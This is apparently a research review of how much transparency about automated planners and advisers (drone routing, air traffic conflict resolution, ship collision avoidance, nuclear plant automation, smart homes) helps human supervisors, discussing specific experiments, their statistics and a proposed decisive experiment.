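*Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026) describes three simulations in which controllers supervised drones using earlier versions of the same interface. The conflict display in the last version helped them detect conflicts, but they couldn't always resolve them, and several losses of separation followed. Zou's participants had only one loss of separation, but the tasks and traffic were too different for a fair comparison.

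The controllers who steered individual drones, much as they would direct crewed aircraft, had the most trouble. Those who closed larger areas with geofences appeared to be safer overall, but their drones' flights were longer. Zou's participants used geofences in only 10 of 128 runs, so they rarely had to predict how the planner would route several drones around a closed area. Janisch writes that the interface did not keep traffic safe in every situation, partly because the software's routing decisions were unpredictable. Janisch also found that showing the limits on drones' routes helped controllers understand how the drones responded to geofences.

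## Does more information improve understanding and supervision?

In a separate laboratory study, Zou looked at whether people understand a route planner better as they see more and more of its workings.

The participants were 40 staff and students at Delft who had a general idea of route planning but didn't know the algorithms. Half studied Informed RRT\*, the sampling planner that Zou also adapted for the drone simulator. The other half studied Theta\*, which searches a grid but can draw paths across it at any angle. Zou divided the information about each planner into six levels, each including everything in the one before.

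| Level | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The final path |
| 1 | The area the planner may search, an ellipse set by the longest permitted path |
| 2 | The grid, or the randomly sampled points |
| 3 | The places the planner examined, with the cost of going through each |
| 4 | The search tree, with all the paths the planner built |
| 5 | An animation of the search |

Participants began at level 1, because some people in early trials couldn't get through all six levels in time. At each level, they could add and remove obstacles and watch the path change. They then answered eight questions about the planner, the same ones at every level, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions included whether the planner would always find the same path in the same situation and what its main disadvantage was.

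### More right answers, but hardly fewer wrong ones

The share of correct answers rose from 32 per cent at level 1 to 54 per cent at level 5 with the grid planner, and from 47 to 63 per cent with the sampling planner. Two questions were true-or-false and six had four options, so guessing every answer would give a score of about 31 per cent.

Zou's counts of the answers are more informative than these averages. The two groups together gave 320 answers at each level:

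| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 126 | 188 |
| Wrong | 135 | 126 |
| "Unable to answer" | 59 | 6 |

Most of the improvement matches the fall in "unable to answer" responses, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Average confidence rose from about 58 to 74, and it tended to rise for wrong answers as well as right ones. This could be a problem in supervision, because a supervisor who confidently misunderstands a planner has no reason to call a colleague, as they could if they knew they didn't understand it.

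Some added detail left people more confused. At each step, the grid planner examines a single point in the middle of a square, but the display coloured in the whole square. Many people concluded that the planner was examining an area. Six of the 20 answered the question about this correctly at level 3, but only one did at level 4.

The grid also confused people. Some had assumed that the planner worked its way from corner to corner around the obstacles, which would explain its straight paths. At level 2 they saw a grid that the paths didn't follow, and had no way to make sense of it. The planner always continues from the most promising place it has found so far, but people watching the animation could see only its jumps, which seemed random.

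In these cases the display conflicted with people's mental model without giving them enough information to correct it. More detail sometimes helped. In the sampling group, correct answers about the search tree fell from 12 at level 1 to 7 at level 3, when people could see scattered points but no branches, and rose to 17 once they had seen the tree and the animation. A sentence of text might have corrected the misunderstanding sooner, and Zou suggests adding text or speech for rules that are hard to infer from a picture.

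The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the displays. Participants answered the same questions five times, with a more detailed display each time, so they had also had the most practice when they reached the animation. Zou decided against reversing the order because someone who has seen level 5 has already seen everything in level 1. A third group that stayed at level 1 for all five rounds would have shown how much people learn just from moving obstacles. The improvements from one level to the next were also too small for the statistical tests to detect. The grid group did significantly better than at level 1 only when they reached the search tree, and the sampling group only when they reached the animation.

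People scored higher overall on the sampling planner (p = 0.004), which Zou had expected to be harder to understand. Zou suggests that its random points make its strategy easy to see. However, the sampling group was already 15 percentage points ahead at level 1, when the screen showed none of these random points, and its lead shrank to 9 percentage points by level 5. Some questions were probably easier to answer for that planner. At level 1, 16 of 20 people correctly judged whether the sampling planner always finds the shortest path, compared with 9 of 20 for the grid planner. The grid planner's paths are so close to the shortest possible that people mistook them for the shortest.

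All eight questions were about how the planner works, not whether a path was safe or where the planner would send a drone after someone closed part of the map. People can evidently learn something about an algorithm by watching it, but a supervisor needs to know whether this knowledge leads to better decisions.

### What the reviews found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency and performance, about half of them military. The results depended on what people had to do. In six experiments, they judged proposals from the automation, and more information generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones. None of these experiments found a change in workload. In another five, people watched the automation and took over when necessary, and the results were moderately positive. In the last six, they only watched, and there was no clear pattern.

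Only two of the 17 experiments found that more information increased workload. That is reassuring about overload, but twelve of the experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants, so they could easily have missed an increase. Van de Merwe and colleagues also couldn't calculate an average effect across the experiments, because some of the papers reported almost no statistics.

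*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) calculated the average effects of transparency across studies. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

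Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

The two analyses don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose ten studies find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.13 to 0.73. The best estimate is a useful improvement, but the data are compatible with no improvement. Results are likely to vary this much when studies use very different displays.

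An average over such displays would be of limited use to a designer anyway, because Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm all as forms of transparency. A designer with room for only one of them needs to know which one produced the benefit.

### Judging a machine's proposals

A 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues is among the most cited in favour of transparency. Participants commanded land, air and sea vehicles defending a base. Software proposed plans for each mission and was wrong in three of every eight missions. The plainest display gave basic information about the plan, a fuller one added the software's reasons, and the fullest added predictions and their uncertainty. With fuller displays, people accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload.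 The effect on trust was less solid, and Skraaning and colleagues point out that it appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

Julia Wright and colleagues found that a little extra detail can undo the benefit of explaining a system's suggestions. Participants guided a convoy while a planner, which was right about two-thirds of the time, suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestions, some also saw the reason for each, and some saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. People who saw the reasons accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who didn't. But those who also saw the age of the report did worse than those who saw only the reasons, and went along with the planner more often. The age of a report is surely relevant, since a threat may have moved, but people had to work out for themselves what it meant for the route.

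The largest body of evidence comes from Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, which ran the experiments with uninhabited vehicles and an automated adviser. The adviser's mistakes are always calculation errors. For example, it might add only 10 minutes to a vehicle's journey for a storm that should add 14, or leave the storm out entirely.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which 193 people each completed 120 missions. Half had an automated adviser that was 65 per cent reliable, and the others had one that was 90 per cent reliable. The plainer display gave the adviser's final figures for each vehicle's journey time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how those figures were calculated, including a symbol for each hazard the adviser had included and the amount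 it had added or subtracted.

People with the fuller display scored 94 per cent on missions where the adviser's plan was right, compared with 88 per cent for people with the plainer display. They made correct decisions in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and reported slightly less workload. People with the plainer display made poorer use of good advice when it came from the less reliable adviser, but the adviser's reliability made no significant difference for people with the fuller display.

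Both displays showed the predicted journey times and fuel use. The extra information was mainly how the adviser had worked them out, although Loft's group describes it as roughly equivalent to projected outcomes in the three-level model. In Zou and Borst's terms, this is engineering transparency, and it helped. That result is some of the best evidence against the view that people who judge a machine's proposals need only goals and outcomes.

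Two features of the experiment make the result less general. Every error was in the calculation, so showing the calculation showed people exactly where to look. Seeing the calculation would have been much less useful if the adviser had calculated perfectly from an out-of-date map. The scoring also favoured the fuller display. Accepting a good plan counted as correct only if participants also judged correctly whether the adviser's information was accurate, so someone could score higher by spotting harmless errors without accepting any more good plans.

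### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

The fuller display didn't help people catch bad advice. When the adviser was 90 per cent reliable, people rejected 65 per cent of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the plainer one. People who had the fuller display and the less reliable adviser rejected 76 per cent. The clues were equally visible with both advisers, so people probably checked them less carefully when the adviser was usually right. Endsley calls this difficulty the automation conundrum.

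The group's other experiments had similar results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* includes a combined analysis of six of them. On average, fuller displays helped people accept correct advice and decide faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. But the displays didn't help people reject wrong advice, and they made people more biased towards agreeing with the adviser.

"Bias" sounds worse than it is. The usual measure is

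c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H and F are again the proportions of good and bad plans that a person accepts, and z is the same conversion as in the formula for sensitivity. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept. Suppose a new display raises H from 0.88 to 0.92 while F stays at 0.35. Sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), improves from 1.56 to 1.79, but c also moves from −0.40 to −0.51. The supervisor now counts as more biased, although they accept exactly as many bad plans as before and more good ones.

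In some experiments, people became less critical. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people whose displays showed more information rejected fewer wrong proposals and were worse at telling good proposals from bad ones.

Rejection is also harder to measure than acceptance. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, each person completed 50 missions with each display, and the adviser was wrong in ten of them. For someone who rejects 65 per cent of wrong plans, chance alone gives a score based on ten missions a standard error of about 15 percentage points. For someone who accepts 90 per cent of the 40 right plans, the standard error is about 5 points. A single experiment that finds a benefit only for acceptance may therefore have missed one for rejection, though the combined analysis makes a large benefit for rejection unlikely.

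Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 80 of every 100 plans are good, raising acceptance of good plans from 88 to 92 per cent while lowering rejection of bad ones from 65 to 60 per cent means that supervisors accept about three more good plans and one more bad one. That is worthwhile if rejecting a good plan and accepting a bad one are equally harmful, but not if accepting the bad one is ten times as harmful. Near an airport, the difference could be far greater, because rejecting a safe detour delays a delivery, while accepting an unsafe one could bring a drone into the path of an aircraft.

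### Encouraging people to check

Letting people choose whether to see a fuller display might encourage them to check reliable automation more closely, since they might study information more carefully if they had asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this idea in two experiments with 161 students in total. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. Of the 161 students, 33 never asked for the fuller display and 16 asked for it every time.

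In the first experiment, some missions carried a larger financial penalty for a wrong choice. Participants asked for the fuller display about equally often in high-stakes missions (40 per cent) and low-stakes missions (37 per cent), and higher stakes didn't improve their decisions. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which higher stakes made people check more and reject more wrong advice. It is unclear why the results differ.

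Telling people how confident the machine is might also prompt them to check at the right moments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions with an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half saw each piece of advice labelled "highly confident", meaning the adviser was 90 per cent confident, or "somewhat confident", meaning 60 per cent.

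The labels made no difference to overall accuracy. People who saw "somewhat confident" took longer and rejected more plans, both good and bad. Plans with that label were still right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the rest, so rejecting them on the label alone was worse than accepting everything. If each label appears on half the missions, someone who accepts every plan is right 75 per cent of the time, and someone who rejects every "somewhat confident" plan is right 65 per cent of the time. The label could therefore help only by prompting people to look more closely, but they mostly treated it as a reason to disagree.

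In an earlier study, pilots received automated icing advice that was right only 25 per cent of the time when the system's confidence was low. Disagreeing with such advice was usually correct, and some pilots routinely did so. The same confidence display can therefore help or not, depending on how inaccurate the low-confidence advice is.

The confidence figures also have to be accurate. Pharmer and colleagues had 56 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from a program called Caskade. Half of them also saw Caskade's confidence in its advice, which made no significant difference to how often they followed it or how safely they steered. But the figures were a poor guide to whether the advice was right. On the hardest problems, Caskade's stated confidence was 65 to 69 per cent, and its advice was wrong 41 per cent of the time. On the easiest, its stated confidence was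 75 to 80 per cent, and its advice was never wrong. Students could hardly have inferred such a large difference in accuracy from a difference of 10 or 15 points in confidence.

### Telling people what the machine is trying to do

Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing information about goals. At sea, a ship that has to give way should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel. In an earlier study, the program based its advice only on safety and efficiency, and students often rejected its advice to turn left, even when this was the safer choice. Pharmer and colleagues added the rules of the sea to the program's calculation and told 72 new students that it used all three factors, without explaining how it scored them.

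The new students followed 61 per cent of the correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier study. They also followed less of the wrong advice, 68 per cent instead of 85. Both improvements came from a short explanation before the task, which took up no room on the screen. Students who knew that the program had considered the rules and still recommended a left turn had a reason to think something more important was at stake.

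This evidence is limited because Pharmer and colleagues changed the program and the instructions together, and compared their students with people from an earlier experiment. The improvement may have come partly from the program giving different advice. Ruling this out would require a second group that used the new program without knowing its criteria. Still, this is one of the few results about goals that doesn't also depend on adding reasons or forecasts to a display.

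### In the control room

Most of these experiments used students and lasted no more than a few hours. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, instead studied licensed operating crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators.

Their first two experiments studied automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent version showed operators the automation's activity beside the component it was acting on, and gave them separate displays for following particular controllers and programs in detail. In the second experiment, the system also announced its activities aloud. Crews with this extra information responded faster, noticed more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex.

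Announcing what had failed improved operators' ratings of their own situation awareness only when the system also announced why. Such ratings can reflect confidence more than awareness, but it makes sense that the cause would matter in practice. An operator who hears that a pump has stopped needs to know whether it lost power or shut itself down to prevent damage, because someone should try to restart it only in the first case. The operator needs this explanation of what happened in the plant, rather than an explanation of an algorithm.

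In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including starting the plant from cold. Extra displays listed its completed, current and upcoming actions. These displays didn't improve the crews' awareness, workload or success. Crews who had them also detected fewer deviations in the process and verified less information.

Skraaning and Jamieson sensibly warn against assuming that transparency works for this kind of automation, but the third experiment differed from the others in where the information appeared as well as in what the automation did. The information about components was mostly where operators were already looking. The information about procedures was on separate screens, which drew their attention away from the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two explanations, the placement of the information and the difficulty of watching a plant and an automated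 operator at once. To choose between them, researchers would have to repeat the third experiment with the procedure information built into the ordinary plant displays.

### What fuller displays leave unknown

These experiments varied very different things, although their authors describe most of them in the same terms.

| Experiment | What people had to begin with | What the fuller version added |
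|---|---|---|
| Zou's planner study | The path and the limit on its length | The algorithm's workings |
| Mercado's vehicle study | Basic facts about the plan | Reasons, then predictions and uncertainty |
| *Transparent Automated Advice* | Priorities and predicted results | The steps of the calculation |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency* | Priorities | Predicted results and the steps of the calculation, together |
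| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | A recommendation | The program's criteria, explained in advance |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, components | The state of the plant | What the automation was doing, and causes of failures |

None of these experiments compared goals alone, outcomes alone and workings alone. Mercado's experiment, like most in the field, only added each new kind of information to the last, so it can't show the effect of each kind by itself.

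This can be misleading. Suppose supervisors catch 50 per cent of bad plans when they know only the planner's goal, and 60 per cent when they are also given either its reasons or forecasts. With both they catch 62 per cent, because reasons and forecasts mostly expose the same mistakes. An experimenter who adds reasons first will report that reasons are worth 10 points and forecasts 2, while one who adds forecasts first will report the opposite. Both will have measured correctly, but a designer who reads only one of the papers will probably choose the wrong display half the time if the two cost different amounts to build.

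Extra information can also fail to help because people already know it. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, participants supervised a simple robot navigating a track. The robot either reported only what it saw and did, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right, or added that it was doing so to avoid a collision. The addition didn't improve situation awareness, probably because participants could already guess why the robot was turning. It did increase reported workload, apparently because there was more to read. This result is weak evidence about whether less obvious goals or outcomes are worth showing.

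Researchers also disagree about which information belongs at which level of the three-level model. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even between displays from the laboratory that invented the model, and sometimes within a single display. They concluded in 2020 that it was too early to accept the model as a validated guide to design.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would independently vary whether a display shows the system's goals, expected outcomes and workings, which gives eight displays. The average effect of showing outcomes would be the average score on the four displays with them minus the average score on the four without. The experimenter could also test whether showing outcomes helps less when people can already see the workings.

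For drone traffic, all eight displays would still show the proposed path, because Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when people also received a recommendation. Supervisors would accept or reject the planner's proposals, and they would predict where it would send the drones after a geofence closed part of the map. Knowing the planner's goal should matter most for those predictions.

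The planner's mistakes would also need to have different causes. In different cases, it might choose a short route when the situation called for a wide margin, use an old position for a crewed aircraft, or miss a good route because its grid was too coarse. If all the mistakes were in the calculation, as in the Australian experiments, the test would favor a display of the calculation, and if they all showed up as a forecast loss of separation, it would favor a display of the forecast.

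The experiment would need many trials because the planner would rarely make mistakes. Measuring one person's rejection rate to within a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 90 wrong proposals, if the person rejects around 65 per cent of them. A planner that is right 80 per cent of the time would have to make about 450 proposals for each display to produce that many. The experimenter could make the planner wrong more often, but people would then check it more carefully than they would check a real one. It would be better to recruit several hundred people, give each of them only one or two of the displays, and let each see only a few mistakes. There aren't enough air traffic controllers for this, so most of the participants would have to be students, and a smaller experiment with controllers could test the most important differences.

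The participants would need plenty of practice and a second task to do at the same time. In the second experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the fuller display gave no advantage in people's first block of missions, but by the third block it made them faster and better at telling good advice from bad. Earlier studies from Loft's group found that fuller displays didn't protect people from the effects of time pressure or a second task, and a supervisor watching sixteen drones will usually have both.

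## Do the needs differ between domains?

Domains differ in how much time people have, how serious a mistake can be, how easily people can check an outcome, and how well they know the work. For example, an air traffic controller separating two airliners may have only a few minutes, while someone who wonders why the heating came on can think about it all evening.

| Domain | Time to decide | Cost of a serious mistake | Checking the outcome | Familiarity |
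|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in mid-flight | Minutes | A collision | Fairly easy, from the predicted distance | Controllers solve such conflicts by hand every day |
| Air traffic flow, planned a day ahead | Hours | Delays and overloaded controllers | Harder, because the effects spread over many flights | Familiar aims, but often a new method |
| Ships on converging courses | Often about 20 minutes | A collision or grounding | Fairly easy if the other ships hold their course | Familiar |
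| Driving | Seconds | A crash | Easy, but often too late | Familiar |
| Intensive-care dosing | Minutes to hours | A patient's life | Hard, because nobody sees what another dose would have done | Familiar |
| Home automation | Usually hours | Mostly money, comfort or privacy | Easy for a cold room, hard for a bad purchase | A familiar place with an unfamiliar system |

Supervisors with little time can't read much, but those who could cause a collision have good reason to check everything. A controller can check fairly well in little time, because checking a predicted distance takes only a glance. A doctor has no similar figure for checking a dose and may need the reasons for it instead. Experienced supervisors need less explanation of the situation, but they usually have their own solution in mind and may disagree with the system's.

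The evidence comes from separate studies that used different displays, so apparent differences between domains may be due to the displays.

### What air traffic controllers preferred

Three European projects, ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS, tested software that proposes how to keep aircraft apart as they cruise between airports.

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm, which scores many sets of possible flight paths by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are, and how many turns the controller would have to order. It then creates new sets by combining and altering existing ones, favouring those with better scores.

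In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the result. The simplest showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely turn and red areas where their paths would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and a solution in case the controller didn't act right away.

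The study had 21 participants. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students, which matches the paper's counts of the experts' jobs and preferences. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

All 11 experts preferred the plainest display, mainly because it let them decide faster. So did six of the ten students, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest that the explanations also failed to explain much:

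| Statement | Conflict | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

People found the fuller displays harder to understand and felt they knew no more about the reasons for the solution. These averages are all whole numbers of ninths, so they probably come from only nine people. Hurter and colleagues also recorded brain activity, which suggested that experts reacted more favourably to the storyboard than they said, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088).

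Hurter and colleagues call the plainest display a "black box", but it included the predicted distance between the aircraft. The experts therefore chose a solution shown with its expected outcome over one that came with a lot more information as well.

The TAPAS team gave controllers similar information in tables. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a three-day simulation of two sectors above Madrid. The software looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. One table listed the aircraft in each conflict, its expected start and end times, its severity and how close the aircraft would come to each other. Another ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to resolve the conflict.

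Even this was more than the controllers wanted. They thought they would mainly need the aircraft involved, the time left, the distance at the closest point of approach, the best solution, and when the diverted aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default and look up others if necessary. They found a separate map of the conflict unhelpful because the radar screen already showed it.

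Valle and colleagues conclude that controllers need little or no further explanation. However, they had decided in advance that the task was too time-critical for explanations of the algorithm, so the controllers never saw any. They also don't report how many controllers took part. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TAPAS*, a summary from the partnership that funded the project, seems to conclude the opposite, that a controller needs a deeper understanding of the software's solutions than someone whose work isn't safety-critical. The two conclusions are compatible if controllers need to understand how a solution will affect the traffic, but the summary doesn't make clear whether it means this.

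### What changed their acceptance

MAHALO tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done, or when they can see more of the reasoning behind it.

Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 controllers took part and that they analysed data from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The MAHALO project's announcement, *SIM2B data collection completed*, gives 16 Swedish controllers, which fits the total of 34 if both excluded participants were Swedish. Other accounts give a total of 35 or 36 without explaining the difference.

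Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they received advice on two of these conflicts, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map. The advice matched either the controller's own habits, the group's habits or an optimised solution that ignored both. Each piece of advice came with one of three displays. The plainest showed the advised heading as a line, the next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest added a text explanation that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and display for both conflicts.

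The choice of display had no significant overall effect. Personal fit mattered, but not always in the expected direction. In Sweden, controllers agreed more with personal advice than with group advice in one conflict, and more than with optimised advice in the other. In Italy, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one conflict. The personal advice was probably not very personal, because it was based on six solutions per conflict and most controllers had not solved each conflict consistently.

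Westin and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they divided the controllers by how much distance they usually left between aircraft. Controllers who usually left about as much as the optimised advice aimed for responded to it just as well or better as the display showed more, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian conflict with the fullest display, the typical controller in the half whose usual distance was closer to the advice left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

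Each half contained only seven or nine people. Comparing the halves on seven measures, in two conflicts per country and with three displays, takes 84 tests, and about four of those would look significant by chance. Westin and colleagues list 11 significant differences, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

The pattern makes sense, because controllers can object to a target of 10.5 nautical miles only if they know that is the target. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of the project, notes that showing controllers more does not necessarily increase acceptance, because some advice is poor. When controllers disagree about the best distance, advice that is good for one can be poor for another.

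MAHALO's displays showed outcomes and constraints but not how the machine learning worked, so the lack of an overall effect is not evidence about whether explaining the algorithms would help.

In ARTIMATION, the experts' reluctance to accept advice seems to have come partly from a difference in goals. The algorithm tended to divert as few aircraft as possible. Experienced controllers said they would sometimes involve more aircraft so that no single flight was affected too much, and they were unsure what the algorithm was taking into account. A sentence explaining how the algorithm scores solutions might resolve that disagreement, which a heat map of safe turns can't do.

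TAPAS controllers were more accommodating and tended to accept solutions they wouldn't have chosen, as long as these solved the conflict. They had three days to get used to the software, while ARTIMATION's whole session took no more than two hours. The TAPAS software was also trained on a year of real traffic, including the instructions controllers gave, so its solutions may have looked more familiar.

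### Detail in training, but not in live work

Participants in both ARTIMATION and TAPAS thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training than at work. A working controller would have to read the explanation, check the proposal and compare it with their own solution while the rest of the traffic kept moving. Some participants feared they would become absorbed in the explanation and lose track of other aircraft. Trainees can take their time, and they need the explanation only until they understand the approach. TAPAS participants largely stopped consulting the explanations once they understood it.

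If a controller handles 12 conflicts an hour and spends 25 seconds reading about each one, the reading takes five minutes of every hour. Half an hour of training that made the reading unnecessary would save as much time as it took within six hours of work. But training can replace only information that stays the same, such as the software's aims and search method, so controllers would still need to read forecasts.

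*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar conclusion from MAHALO and ARTIMATION. It suggests that showing controllers the separation a solution will achieve is enough in time-critical situations, and recommends letting them choose what else to see and when. A later project, CODA, is developing an assistant for controllers' less critical tasks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that gives brief reasons and always shows whether the controller or the assistant is responsible for a task. Supervisors need this information about responsibility only when the division of work changes during a shift.

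The case for training with more detailed displays still rests mostly on opinion. Neither ARTIMATION nor TAPAS tested whether people who train with them become better supervisors. ARTIMATION's participants also disagreed about which display would be best for training. Two warned that trainees who used such tools too early might copy the software's strategy before developing their own.

Planners with hours to spare felt much the same way, so lack of time can't be the only reason for leaving out the algorithm. TAPAS also tested software for flow managers, who work a day ahead to prevent too many aircraft from entering a sector at once. In the software, each simulated flight could add as much as ten minutes of delay at a time until the overloads disappeared. The managers could inspect the solution at every step and see a decision tree for each flight.

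They said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step detail during operations. They wanted to know how a plan would affect each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect, and to be able to trace a result down to individual flights. They already trust CASA, an algorithm that assigns delays automatically, because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them. José Manuel Cordero, who worked on TAPAS, told CORDIS that beyond some point explanations become too complex to add value, and "users simply have to trust the underlying logic".

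The flow managers didn't need to see every step of the calculation, but they did ask for a guarantee that the software wouldn't favour any airline or country.

### Ships

Navigators have more time than controllers, but they are less certain what other traffic will do. Van de Merwe (2023) describes an analysis of what navigators would need to supervise automatic collision avoidance. It combined navigator interviews, bridge observations, case studies and expert workshops. According to the dissertation that followed, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 11 navigators took part.

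*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) sorts the resulting information into what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. A computer works in that order, but *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, also by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, proposes almost the reverse for the supervisor. Supervisors first need to know whether the system can avoid a collision, so the basic display shows its decision and planned actions. In one example, the system plans to give way by turning the ship 12 degrees to starboard, and the radar shows the ship's track for the next 18 minutes.

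The next layer shows which other ships the system classifies as dangerous and where there is room to manoeuvre. The last layer adds everything the system has detected and the state of its sensors. "Reasoning" here therefore mostly means facts about the traffic. A navigator who sees that the system has not accounted for a fishing boat can respond without knowing how it scores routes.

Van de Merwe and colleagues present their order as a plausible starting point. The dissertation reports a later experiment with 34 navigators in which transparency affected situation awareness and performance, but not workload.

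Navigators who tried a real product also valued forecasts most. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students. Each steered a simulated ship through three encounters, some with and some without advice from a system made by Wärtsilä. They thought the feature that did most for safety was "play ahead", which simulates a manoeuvre on the chart to show how the situation would unfold.

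But they also wanted to know how and why the system arrived at its suggestions. Several called it a black box and said they would hesitate to trust it. They argued for more transparency even though they knew that more information could overload them. They asked more strongly for reasons than the TAPAS controllers did, although these navigators were steering the ships themselves with the system's advice, not supervising a system that steered for them.

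One reason for wanting to know more is that the Wärtsilä system's forecast assumes other ships will keep their course and speed. A ship at 15 knots covers five nautical miles in 20 minutes, so if it turns by 10 degrees at the start, it ends up nearly 0.9 nautical miles from where the system expected it. That is more than the minimum passing distance of 0.5 nautical miles used in the trials. A navigator who doesn't know about the assumption could trust a forecast that is already wrong.

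Navigators, like the participants in MAHALO, judged advice by comparing it with their own plans, and they liked suggestions that matched. If an early suggestion didn't match, they quickly dismissed the system, but they were more forgiving of a mismatch later.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried to explain such mismatches by comparing the system's manoeuvre with an alternative a navigator might expect. Their planner adds up separate penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules of the sea, changing speed and so on. The explanation describes, in terms a navigator would recognise, the penalty on which the proposed manoeuvre most improves on the alternative.

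For example, suppose the planner scores its own manoeuvre 40 for collision risk and 15 for leaving the planned course, and scores the alternative 90 and 5, where lower is better. The largest advantage is in collision risk, so the screen might show that the ship will pass at 0.8 nautical miles instead of 0.3. This turns a score into an expected outcome. But the method uses only the scores on which the system's choice is better, so the explanation leaves out that the alternative stays closer to the planned course, which a supervisor deciding whether to overrule the system would also want to know.

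Four experienced officers who tried the explanations found them helpful for understanding the system's objectives and especially valuable when several ships were involved, though the explanations could add to their workload. ARTIMATION's participants found the heat map and storyboard less useful in complex conflicts. The ship explanations were much shorter, which may explain the contrasting views better than the difference between ships and aircraft does, but four people are too few to tell.

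### Homes

People at home are rarely in a hurry, and misunderstanding a thermostat seldom endangers their lives. If time pressure were the only reason people don't ask about algorithms, we would expect home users to ask about them.

*Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) describes two workshops in which 20 university staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival were shown optimistic and pessimistic versions of life in an automated house. In the pessimistic version, windows opened for no obvious reason, unwanted products arrived, and the house sent its owner's car away for recycling.

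The participants insisted that the house should account for what it did, but they didn't want to know its inner workings. One pointed out that people already live in houses they don't understand, "unless you know what's going on in a gas boiler". Another replied that people do understand the thermostat. The participants did want to know the system's "agenda" and the business model behind it. When the house replaced the car, one participant asked whether the motive was to give good advice or to sell cars.

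This emphasizes goals far more than the air traffic studies do. A conflict-solving program is designed to keep aircraft apart, which is also the controller's aim, so the controller can usually take its purpose for granted. A household can't assume that a company shares its interests. One participant imagined a washing machine breaking down and the house ordering a spare part that wears out quickly, because this suits the manufacturer. The owner would see that a part had arrived and that the machine worked again, and the outcome would look fine for months.

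The same explanation fits the flow managers' worry that some airlines might be favoured. People seem to ask about a system's goals when it might serve someone else's interests, and they are less likely to ask when they already know the goal, as participants in the drone traffic survey did.

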